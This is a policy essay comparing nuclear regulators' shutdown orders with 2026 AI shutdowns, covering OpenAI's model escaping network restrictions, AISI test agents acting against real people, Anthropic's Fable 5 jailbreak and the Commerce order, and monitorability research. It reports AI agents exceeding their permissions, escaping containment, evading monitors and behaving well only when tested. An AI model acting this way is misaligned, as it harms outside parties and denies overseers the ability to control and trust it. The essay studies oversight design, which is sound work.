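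Testing a dangerous model carries its own risk, however. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, agents with internet access went outside their task and took sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October. A shutdown also achieves less once an agent has reached outside systems, because turning off the developer's chips does not undo changes the agent has made on other people's computers.

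### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models on research jobs that let them execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided job by job what else could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold.

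The August statement also set a rule that resembles a technical specification. Staff are expected to pause an activity if monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI does not seem to have met that standard the next month. On 20 September, a research model working on a question found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI published a report on the incident but, unlike a reactor operator that exceeds a safety limit, it did not need anyone's permission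 to carry on.

OpenAI chose to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The public learned of the pause about five days after the incident, when OpenAI said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The company abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned a new one. It also delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, under its own standard. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

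In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different safeguards for research, employee use and public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central halt system that the company has also built for its research computers. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works even if the researcher's own program has no stop function, and it cuts off output if the system itself fails. The design is sound and addresses the kind of failure that let the September run continue. Someone at OpenAI still has to decide when to use the system, or write the rule that triggers it.

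No outside body appears to have controlled any of the restarts. In September, work was to resume once OpenAI had validated its own fixes and finished more adversarial testing. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations of the July break-in, but neither had the power to keep anything switched off. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which METR and three other organisations would examine its models and safeguards on site, with rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods similar to those at Millstone. The announcement came more than six weeks after training had resumed.

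In one way, OpenAI's pauses were more voluntary than most reactor outages. Owners often shut reactors because they expected an order. OpenAI was under pressure from lawmakers and its own researchers, but it had little reason to fear a federal shutdown order, since President Trump had said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop costly work without such an order.

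The restarts are less reassuring. OpenAI does not have the long record of unfinished improvement programmes that Millstone's owner had, but a company whose rivals are still training has a reason to decide early that restarting is safe, and nobody outside OpenAI could have made it wait.

### When the model supplies the evidence

FirstEnergy misled the NRC about Davis-Besse, but the reactor's steel did not change when workers finally inspected it. An AI model's behaviour can depend on what it is told or can infer about its situation. Much of the evidence about a model is also its own output, including its answers to test questions, its accounts of what it did and the written reasoning ("chain of thought") it produces as it works.

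Unlike a reactor, a model can behave well while it is being tested, as the control room operators at Peach Bottom could while inspectors were watching. The NRC addressed this by asking witnesses about earlier nights. An AI regulator could similarly examine logs of what a model did in ordinary use.

Agents produce far more records than people can read. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically use one advanced model to check another's actions and reasoning. A model is "monitorable" to the extent that such checks can catch it doing something wrong. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

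Written reasoning is particularly useful because a model that writes down an intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that does not. But research, including work by Anthropic, has found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives or goals (Fortune, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning. A regulator could reasonably take that as a sign of good practice, but not as proof that the reasoning is reliable.

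Suppose a regulator thinks a model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and it has a test that catches 90% of unsafe models and never fails a safe one. If the model passes, that chance falls to about 2%. But if half of the unsafe models behave well whenever they are tested, the test catches only 45% of unsafe models, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 12%. The regulator sees the same result in both cases and may not know which case it is in.

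Adding monitors helps less if they share weaknesses. If two monitors each miss 10% of violations for unrelated reasons, only 1% of violations will get past both. If a developer builds them from similar models, they may miss many of the same violations, and close to 10% could get past both.

AI developers have kinds of evidence that nuclear engineers lack. They can run the same model thousands of times under slightly different conditions and record everything it does. They can also measure what happens inside it. The first layer of OpenAI's monitoring, for example, uses detectors to inspect a model's internal activity for each small piece of text it generates, so it does not depend on the model's description of itself. These methods could eventually make a model easier to examine than a company's safety culture, which remained hard to judge at Millstone even after two years of review.

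The evidence does not yet amount to the kind of safety argument that a reactor's operator has to make. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. The company hoped that these would develop into full safety cases, which are organised arguments backed by evidence, but acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

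A developer might want a model to help write these documents. Guerra and Khlaaf objected to a similar practice in the nuclear industry, where companies have begun using language models to draft licensing papers. They argued that licensing is meant to make people reason about why a plant is safe, and that generating the documents automatically defeats that purpose. The objection is stronger when a model drafts an argument about itself.

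All this makes reasonable assurance a harder standard to apply to AI. A regulator could have doubts about an AI model as serious as those the NRC had about Davis-Besse, but no inspection can yet reliably settle them. The regulator might then have good grounds for stopping the model but no clear way to decide when the developer could restart it.

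## How did the June 2026 order against two AI models compare with an NRC order?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It didn't order a shutdown, but Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. They were offline within hours, much faster than the NRC closed Peach Bottom. But the government published no findings, set no test for lifting the restriction and gave Anthropic no hearing.

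### From a bypass to a letter

Anthropic released the two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it for cyber defence. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. A person close to the company said the government had helped to test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

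Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around those safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later confirmed that they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary about it on 11 June, according to Axios' *"They screwed us"* (2026). In July, the Commerce Department's head of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported.

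Officials first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily. David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had previously led the White House's AI work, wrote on 13 June that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reprinted part of Sacks's account. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Both accounts could be partly true, since Anthropic could have declined to withdraw the model but been willing to fix it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cited a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 from the market.

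At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He wrote that "until further notice" the company needed a licence to give either model to any foreign person, wherever they were, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restriction covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic.

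The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and it disabled both models worldwide that night. Its other models stayed online.

### How access came back

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day for the next two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, but left the ban on Fable 5 in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

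Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to Frenkel and Swanson, reporters who saw his letter, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The detailed terms remained secret.

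Anthropic announced more specific steps. It had trained a new classifier that blocked, in over 99% of cases, the technique Amazon found, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable future models and to their safeguards.

Mythos 5 came back first, which is odd because it was the less guarded model. Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but that was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted organisations that were meant to have its full abilities. Officials probably had another worry. Axios reported that they had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given a Mythos model to a foreign telecommunications company that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic had withdrawn that company's access.

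### Two accounts of the danger

Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, but he gave no supporting facts. An official gave a third reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

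These reasons require different remedies. Anthropic could repair a bypass but not strengthen the government's defences, and the risk of foreign spies using a powerful model might never go away. The company couldn't tell from the letter which concern it had to address.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same night, said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company described the flaws it had seen as few, minor and already known. By 30 June it had found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. At least eight other models could write the same exploit code.

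Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong stake in the result, but outsiders with the Amazon report could easily repeat them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter supporting the company within two days. Anthropic also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own AI testing body, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

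However, the comparison with weaker models doesn't completely answer the government's argument. Fable 5's safeguards restricted access to the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself described as better than any other model's. Someone who got past a weaker model's safeguards would gain access to weaker abilities. A narrow failure of Fable 5's safeguards might also have been the first sign of a wider one, much as the cracks at Oconee were a warning about other reactors.

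Anthropic's best reply was that outside testers, including the US and UK governments, had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had also set the classifiers to block a lot of harmless work, so that a small failure would let through only harmless work.

Testers could have investigated this by trying to extend Amazon's technique on a copy of the model. Kessler told the House committee that the government makes its own assessments and named CAISI as the body responsible, but the Commerce Department published none with its order. On the public evidence, Anthropic's account of the bypass is more convincing. The government may have had more alarming evidence that it kept secret, which is one reason an emergency order needs some form of review.

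### The orders side by side

The table compares Lutnick's letter of 12 June with the order that closed Peach Bottom and the one the NRC drafted for Davis-Besse.

| | Peach Bottom order, 1987 | Davis-Besse draft, 2001 | Commerce letter, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Atomic Energy Act and the reactors' licences | The same | Export control law of 2018 and a rule on foreign military intelligence |
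| Stated standard | No reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely | No reasonable assurance without inspections; a "potentially hazardous condition" | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence |
| Findings | Staff had slept on duty for at least five months, and managers knew or should have known | Detailed evidence from Davis-Besse and similar reactors, kept internal because the NRC never issued the order | None published, and no specifics given to Anthropic |
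| Signatory | Head of the NRC's staff | Director of the reactor office (never signed) | Commerce secretary |
| Time to comply | 36 hours | About a month | Immediate |
| Hearing | Available after the order took effect | Would have been available after the order took effect | None offered, though Anthropic could apply for licences |
| Conditions for restart | A detailed plan that the NRC approved | Inspections showing no significant defects | None stated |
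| Similar systems | Notice to all operators, with no action required | Bulletin to 69 reactors, with those at most risk asked to inspect first | No equivalent order against rival models |

The legal basis for the June 2026 order is less certain than the NRC's undisputed authority to stop a reactor it has licensed, because it is unclear whether someone who uses an AI model over the internet has received an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the law did not already cover it.

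The government could argue that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own systems on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found this unpersuasive because the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempts ordinary compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes work out the original code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic and thought a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build cyberweapons. But Lutnick's letter covered both models in full, not particular answers. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the directive.

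Using export law also made the order poorly targeted. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, every American could have kept using Fable 5 and the bypass, while some of the company's own engineers would have lost access to the model they needed to repair. An export licence would also do little about a model that acts without instructions. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Nationality was irrelevant to that danger, whereas the NRC's orders at least applied directly to the hazard that concerned the agency.

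### Rivals and private deals

The NRC treated reactors differently but gave its reasons. In November 2001 its staff were preparing an order against a second reactor, D.C. Cook Unit 2, but dropped it after the owner justified a short delay. Travers sent the commissioners a memo recording why Davis-Besse's owner had not yet justified one. After workers found the hole in the Davis-Besse lid, the NRC asked other operators about their inspections and explained in the Federal Register (2003) why those inspections needed to improve.

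Four members of Congress, two from each party, pressed the Commerce Department on this point in a letter on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They asked whether other available models had the same ability, whether officials had judged them all by the same standard, and what would persuade the department to lift the restriction. OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners on 26 June, but it did so at the government's request before releasing the model generally, whereas Anthropic received a legal order three days after a general release.

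The NRC was not fully open either. It marked the Davis-Besse draft as not for public disclosure, and it began the final round of bargaining with a private telephone call. But the operator then presented its offer at a public meeting, and its promises were specific enough to check. Those that Travers listed for the commissioners included a shutdown date and an operating temperature. Anthropic's commitments, as Lutnick summarised them, were much vaguer, and he alone would decide whether the company had kept them.

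The NRC was stricter with the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 2004 than the government was with Anthropic. It issued a binding order for annual independent assessments over five years along with the letter lifting its restriction on the plant (NRC, *EA-03-214*). In Anthropic's case, nobody outside the government and the company had a formal role in checking compliance.

### Proof of speed, or a power to punish?

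The episode showed that the federal government can act very quickly. About a day passed between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter, compared with a week between the tip about Peach Bottom and the NRC's order. The NRC took 110 days after its bulletin on cracked nozzles to produce the final draft of an order for Davis-Besse. A Commerce Department spokesman praised the department's speed, and Kessler told the House committee that AI companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

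That speed could matter a great deal if a model were helping attackers break into hospitals or power grids. But it depended partly on Anthropic, which complied within hours and did more than the letter required. A developer able to sort its users by nationality could have complied while keeping its model running for most Americans.

Kessler also acknowledged that no other department had formally reviewed the decision, and said that none needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments would have been involved in an ordinary export licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department often uses private letters like this one to stop shipments of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one so broadly. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order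 that set up voluntary testing of advanced models and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

Critics suspected that the government was punishing a company it disliked. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June restrictions. An administration official complained to Axios that "they screwed us", and a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the solution might be for the company to change its attitude.

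There is also evidence against this theory. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. A week after the letter, President Trump said he did not see the company as a security threat and it had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

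The public record doesn't prove that the order was meant as punishment. But without written findings or a common standard, a punitive order would have looked the same as an honest one. Lutnick's explanation in September of why he now trusted Anthropic did not make the motive clearer. "They've done what we asked," he said in an interview quoted in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). "They're back on the right side." The NRC also demanded better attitudes at Peach Bottom, but it had first documented sleeping operators, and its staff published their reasons for accepting the restart plan.

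Unpredictability is itself harmful. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 3 August, five Democrats warned that customers and allies might turn to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without notice. They wrote that one Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension. This doesn't prove lasting damage, but the NRC did not face the same problem with Peach Bottom, because nobody could quickly replace that plant with a Chinese reactor.

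Anthropic objected to how the government had used its power, not to the power itself. Two days before the letter, Amodei had called for the government to be able to block models that outside testers find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism.

### What would fairness have cost in time?

Several NRC procedures would have answered much of this complaint, and most would have delayed the shutdown by little or nothing.

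Written findings would have taken the longest, though still not long. The NRC's investigators spent a few days questioning witnesses before the Peach Bottom order. The Commerce Department already had Amazon's report and could have summarised it in a page, leaving out the technique to prevent copying. If even a few hours mattered, the department could have issued the order first and sent the findings the next day.

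Testing rival models would also have been quick. Anthropic claimed on the night of 12 June that it had already confirmed that other models had the ability shown in the report. CAISI could have run the same comparison over a weekend, either before the order or while it was in force. If the results matched Anthropic's, the government would have had to treat the rivals the same way or explain why Fable 5 was different.

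A hearing after the shutdown would not have delayed it, but the NRC's timetable is too slow for this kind of case. The NRC usually allows 20 days to answer an order, which would have given Anthropic until 2 July, the day after Fable 5 returned. A motion challenging an order's immediate effect is quicker and fits better, but there is no deadline for ruling on it.

Clear restart conditions would mainly have affected the end of the process. They might have shortened it, because Anthropic could have started on a specific repair on the first night. They could also have lengthened it, since Peach Bottom's owner needed 19 months to produce a plan that the NRC would accept, and a regulator that publishes a strict test can't quietly waive it when customers and allies complain. The informal talks with Anthropic took 18 days, and its customers benefited from the speed.

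Requiring a career official rather than a cabinet secretary to sign the order would have taken no extra time. But it would have offered only modest protection if the president could dismiss that official or the agency head for refusing.

None of these procedures would help much if companies were afraid to use them. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding, complied and negotiated, while a customer went to court. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and, as Bove pointed out, an open dispute with the administration could have interfered with the sale. A developer in that position might well give up its right to a hearing to get its model back sooner, as Millstone's owner did when it consented to the NRC's order in 1996.

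## What rules would the nuclear record suggest for an AI regulator with shutdown power?

The nuclear record suggests that an AI regulator should decide in advance what evidence is enough to shut down a model, and that a shutdown should be automatic if the developer misses a required safety test. The regulator should also record its reasons when it makes a decision, gather some of its own evidence, protect people who report dangers, and tell the developer what it must do to restart the model. Most of these rules are meant to prevent mistakes like those made at Davis-Besse. All of them have drawbacks, and a president who controls the regulator could abuse some of them.

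### When to stop a model

In the 2001 Davis-Besse case, NRC staff had no guidance on what counted as adequate evidence of a hazard, and several thought they needed proof of a leak. An AI regulator should therefore write down the conditions for a shutdown and the standard of proof. For example, it might shut down a model when it has adequate evidence of a specific danger that the developer has not ruled out. The rule should also state that failures in similar models count as evidence. The NRC accepted that kind of inference in 1979 but hesitated over it at Davis-Besse.

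No written rule specified the conditions for issuing the June 2026 directive against Anthropic. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarised legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's complaint about the directive, which was that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it.

A trigger written in advance may not suit the next danger. Nobody at the NRC had listed corrosion of the reactor lid as a reason to close Davis-Besse, and a developer could train a model to score just below any published number. These are good reasons not to rely on numbers alone, but they don't justify having no written trigger. The regulator could list a few events that always require a shutdown, such as a model tampering with its own monitoring, and apply the general standard to everything else.

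Another rule could allow a developer to run a model only while it holds a current pass on each required safety test. The NRC's 2001 bulletin gave operators a date for inspecting their nozzles, but nothing happened automatically to a plant that missed it, and FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, even gained from not having inspected. By contrast, some technical specifications require a plant to shut down without an order. Congress or a state would have to pass a law to create a similar requirement for AI.

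An automatic stop could penalize a developer that misses a test through no fault of its own. Few people and machines could inspect nozzles in 2001, and a hostile AI regulator could shut down a model by being slow to send testers. The law should allow one short extension, but only if the regulator caused the delay or the developer can show that the danger is lower than it seemed. D.C. Cook Unit 2 would have qualified because its recent idle month had given its cracks less time to grow, but FirstEnergy's fuel delivery would not have justified an extension.

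An AI regulator should also set a date after which new promises cannot postpone its decision. NRC staff voted on FirstEnergy's last-minute offer within hours, before they understood what its "dedicated operator" would do. An AI regulator could stop accepting promises two weeks before a test is due and from then on consider only test results and corrections of fact.

This would sometimes mean turning down a useful offer. FirstEnergy's late concessions roughly halved the crack growth that its original plan would have allowed. But the company had almost three months to offer them and did so only when an order looked close. If the regulator refused late offers, developers would probably make their offers earlier, while the regulator still had time to check them. A developer could also make the same promises after a shutdown, as part of its case for restarting.

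### Reasons and money

The NRC did not explain its Davis-Besse compromise in writing until a year later, so outsiders could not tell how much of the reasoning came before the inspection. An AI regulator should sign a dated statement of its reasons, including votes and dissents, before any decision takes effect, even a decision to leave a model running. This rule matters most for decisions not to act, which, unlike orders, might otherwise leave no written record.

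Officials who expect publication may write for lawyers and voice their doubts only by phone. Much of what outsiders know about Davis-Besse comes from frank internal emails that NRC staff might not have written if they had expected publication. A detailed account of a model's weakness could also help attackers, so the regulator could publish a page of reasons at once and the technical details after the developer has fixed the fault. There is no complete solution to officials' caution about what they write, but a short, compulsory record is still better than none.

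The NRC's leaders also gave different accounts of when an operator's costs should count, so an AI regulator's rules should settle this. The developer's losses should not affect whether the evidence meets the trigger, but they could affect the choice between two measures that would remove the danger equally well, such as switching off one tool or the whole model.

Harm to customers is different, particularly if a hospital or power company depends on the model. The regulator should consider that harm openly and help arrange a substitute, but it should not let the developer cite its customers as a reason to avoid a test.

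An economist might reply that every safety rule puts a price on risk, even if only implicitly. Suppose that stopping a model would cost $1 billion and remove a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 billion accident. The expected benefit would be only $10,000, far less than the cost. The regulator should weigh cost against risk when it sets the trigger for a shutdown, and it should do so in public, before it knows which company will pay. If it waits until a developer is asking for leniency, the developer's estimates of cost and risk will dominate the discussion.

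### Evidence and tips

The NRC gathered its own evidence at Peach Bottom but relied heavily on the company's account at Davis-Besse. An AI regulator should run some tests itself and read logs of ordinary use that the developer did not select. When outside auditors do the testing, the regulator should choose what they examine, as the NRC and Connecticut's advisory council did at Millstone.

The government may not have the staff for this. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) called for rebuilding government expertise immediately. A regulator with too few experts could misread its own tests and end up with worse evidence than the developer's. It could hire auditors, but they have a reason to please the companies they examine. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that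 Rif Saurous, of the AI evaluation group METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them.

In November, California's advisers sensibly proposed that the state license auditors, and that it could revoke the licence of any auditor that lost its independence or expertise. They also suggested that officials consider assigning auditors to companies. Assigning them would answer the objection Millstone's residents raised to engineers picked by the operator.

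Regulators also need people inside companies to tell them where to look. The people who reported the sleeping at Peach Bottom were contractors, and a law that protected only current employees would not have covered them. California's advisers recommended extending the state's protection for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees. The law should also set a deadline for the regulator to begin checking a tip, since one Millstone worker waited more than three years for the NRC's first letter about a complaint. The regulator should make its own checks before it alerts the company. When the NRC received a tip about Peach Bottom's guards in 2007, it alerted the company first and missed the problem.

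Most of the workers' complaints at Millstone mattered little for safety, and an AI regulator might receive hundreds of weak ones. Some could come from rivals or from employees with a grudge. But a tip would only start an inquiry, and the regulator would need adequate evidence before it shut anything down. Sorting through weak complaints is probably worth the effort if a few of them expose a problem like the one at Peach Bottom.

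### When to restart

The owners of Peach Bottom and Millstone did not know at the start what the NRC would require for a restart. An AI shutdown order should state the restart test. The regulator could add a requirement later only if it found a new danger and explained it in writing. The regulator would assign an outside firm to verify the repair and report to the regulator and the developer at the same time. The firm could not seek other work from that developer for a year afterwards. The NRC waived such a ban at Millstone, but the AI regulator could not.

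Fixed criteria can encourage a company to repair only what they cover. The review at Peach Bottom found a huge maintenance backlog because the NRC could look beyond the problem of sleeping operators. The risk is greater with AI because a developer could train its model to pass the restart test without removing the underlying fault. The regulator should therefore publish what it will test for but keep the test questions secret. Connecticut's council took a similar precaution when it chose which systems outsiders would check at Millstone.

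A developer also needs protection from a regulator that delays its decision indefinitely. Once the outside firm has reported a successful repair, the regulator should have a fixed period, perhaps ten days, to approve the restart or explain its refusal.

### A request for seven more weeks

Suppose a regulator requires developers to test by 31 December whether their models try to break out of a sealed computer environment. Six similar models have taken the test, and five broke out. A seventh developer asks to wait until 18 February, when it plans to replace its model anyway. It says its specialists are busy with the new version and its own earlier tests found nothing wrong. In return, it offers to limit its agents to shorter tasks and to have an employee watch for alerts.

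Under the Davis-Besse approach, the regulator would draft an order and then telephone the developer to ask what else it could offer. Its staff would meet for a few hours and agree that a serious incident before 18 February was unlikely. They might well be right, but they would still not know whether the model breaks out, and they would have had no time to check whether the developer's promises made much difference. The regulator would accept the offer and explain its reasons in writing months later.

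Under the proposed rules, the developer would have to make its case by 17 December. It would get no extension because its specialists were busy or a replacement was planned, since neither reduces the danger. It could still avoid a stop by running the test in the remaining two weeks. Otherwise, the model would go offline on 31 December, for the public and for the developer's own staff, while an outside firm tested a sealed copy. The model could return as soon as it passed, but if it failed, the developer would have to repair it and have it tested again.

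Either approach could turn out to be a mistake. As an illustration, suppose that:

- The test takes ten days, and each day offline costs the developer and its customers $10 million, or $100 million in all.
- A serious break-in would cost $10 billion.
- The chance that the seventh model would break out is 75%, which is what Laplace's rule of succession gives after five failures in six.
- If the model does have this fault, it has a 2% chance of causing a serious break-in during the seven weeks.

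| Decision | If the model is sound (25%) | If the model is faulty (75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Allow seven more weeks | No loss | Expected loss of $200 million |
| Stop until tested | $100 million lost needlessly | $100 million lost, plus repairs, but the danger ends |

On these figures, waiting has an expected cost of $150 million (75% of $200 million), compared with $100 million for stopping. Stopping would therefore be the better policy, even though the regulator would stop a sound model about one time in four.

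The least reliable figure is the 2% chance that a faulty model causes a break-in, which nobody can measure well. Stopping is cheaper only if that chance is above about 1.3%, so a developer who put it at 0.5% and a regulator who put it at 2% would reach opposite conclusions. The NRC and FirstEnergy disagreed by much more than that about how often a nozzle would fail. The result also depends heavily on the evidence from similar models. If only one of the six had failed, the chance of a fault would be 25%, and the 1.3% threshold would rise to 4%.

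If the regulator could remove the danger with a narrower stop, cutting off the model's internet access and its ability to run code at a cost of $2 million a day, the threshold would fall from 1.3% to about 0.3%. A regulator that can intervene briefly and on a small scale can reasonably act on weaker evidence. But running the test on time is cheapest, and an automatic stop gives the developer a strong reason to do so.

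### Three proposals from 2026

None of the three main proposals for an AI shutdown power had become law by late November 2026. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives in July. In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill among lawmakers. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarised California's recommendations in November.

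| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft bill | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of four kinds of incident has occurred outside testing | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An emergency in which the developer refuses to contain its system |
| Who decides | Secretary of homeland security | Federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | State officials |
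| Review | After the stop, by the secretary and then a federal appeals court | Before the stop, by the judge | No procedure in the governor's summary |
| Restart test | None | None in news reports of the draft | None in the governor's summary |

All three could fail to stop the model in the seven-week example. No incident has occurred, the failures of similar models do not show that a catastrophe is imminent, and the developer is offering to cooperate.

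The Kill Switch Act would let the secretary respond to some warning signs before any harm occurs. Only one of its four kinds of incident requires harm, which must be at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The other three are interfering with a lawful instruction to shut the model down, hiding a capability or action from monitoring, and a loss of control.

But the bill excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", which is where many warning signs appear. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have covered the incident. The bill also applies only to companies that offer their models to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them, so a developer that kept its models in-house would be exempt. The drafters refer to "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident when they describe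 the gradual controls that developers should be able to apply. That would be a better standard for shutdown orders.

The bill does well on speed and evidence. The secretary could demand documents and sworn testimony, and the developer would have to preserve the model's weights and records. A developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. But silence would count as a refusal, so the secretary could reject the request without giving reasons. The secretary would have to explain the order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline. A company that ignored an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

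Anthropic's draft is much more cautious. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other department or official could suspend a model. The June directive would have failed this test unless the Commerce Department had persuaded a judge that a catastrophe was imminent.

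The numbers resemble those in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. According to an analysis published by the California State Assembly, the law uses its numbers to define certain risks, and developers have to explain how they manage those risks. Anthropic would use a similar threshold for shutdown and add the word "imminent". At Davis-Besse, NRC staff lacked reasonable assurance of safety but agreed unanimously that an accident before February was unlikely, so they would have had no grounds to stop the reactor under Anthropic's standard.

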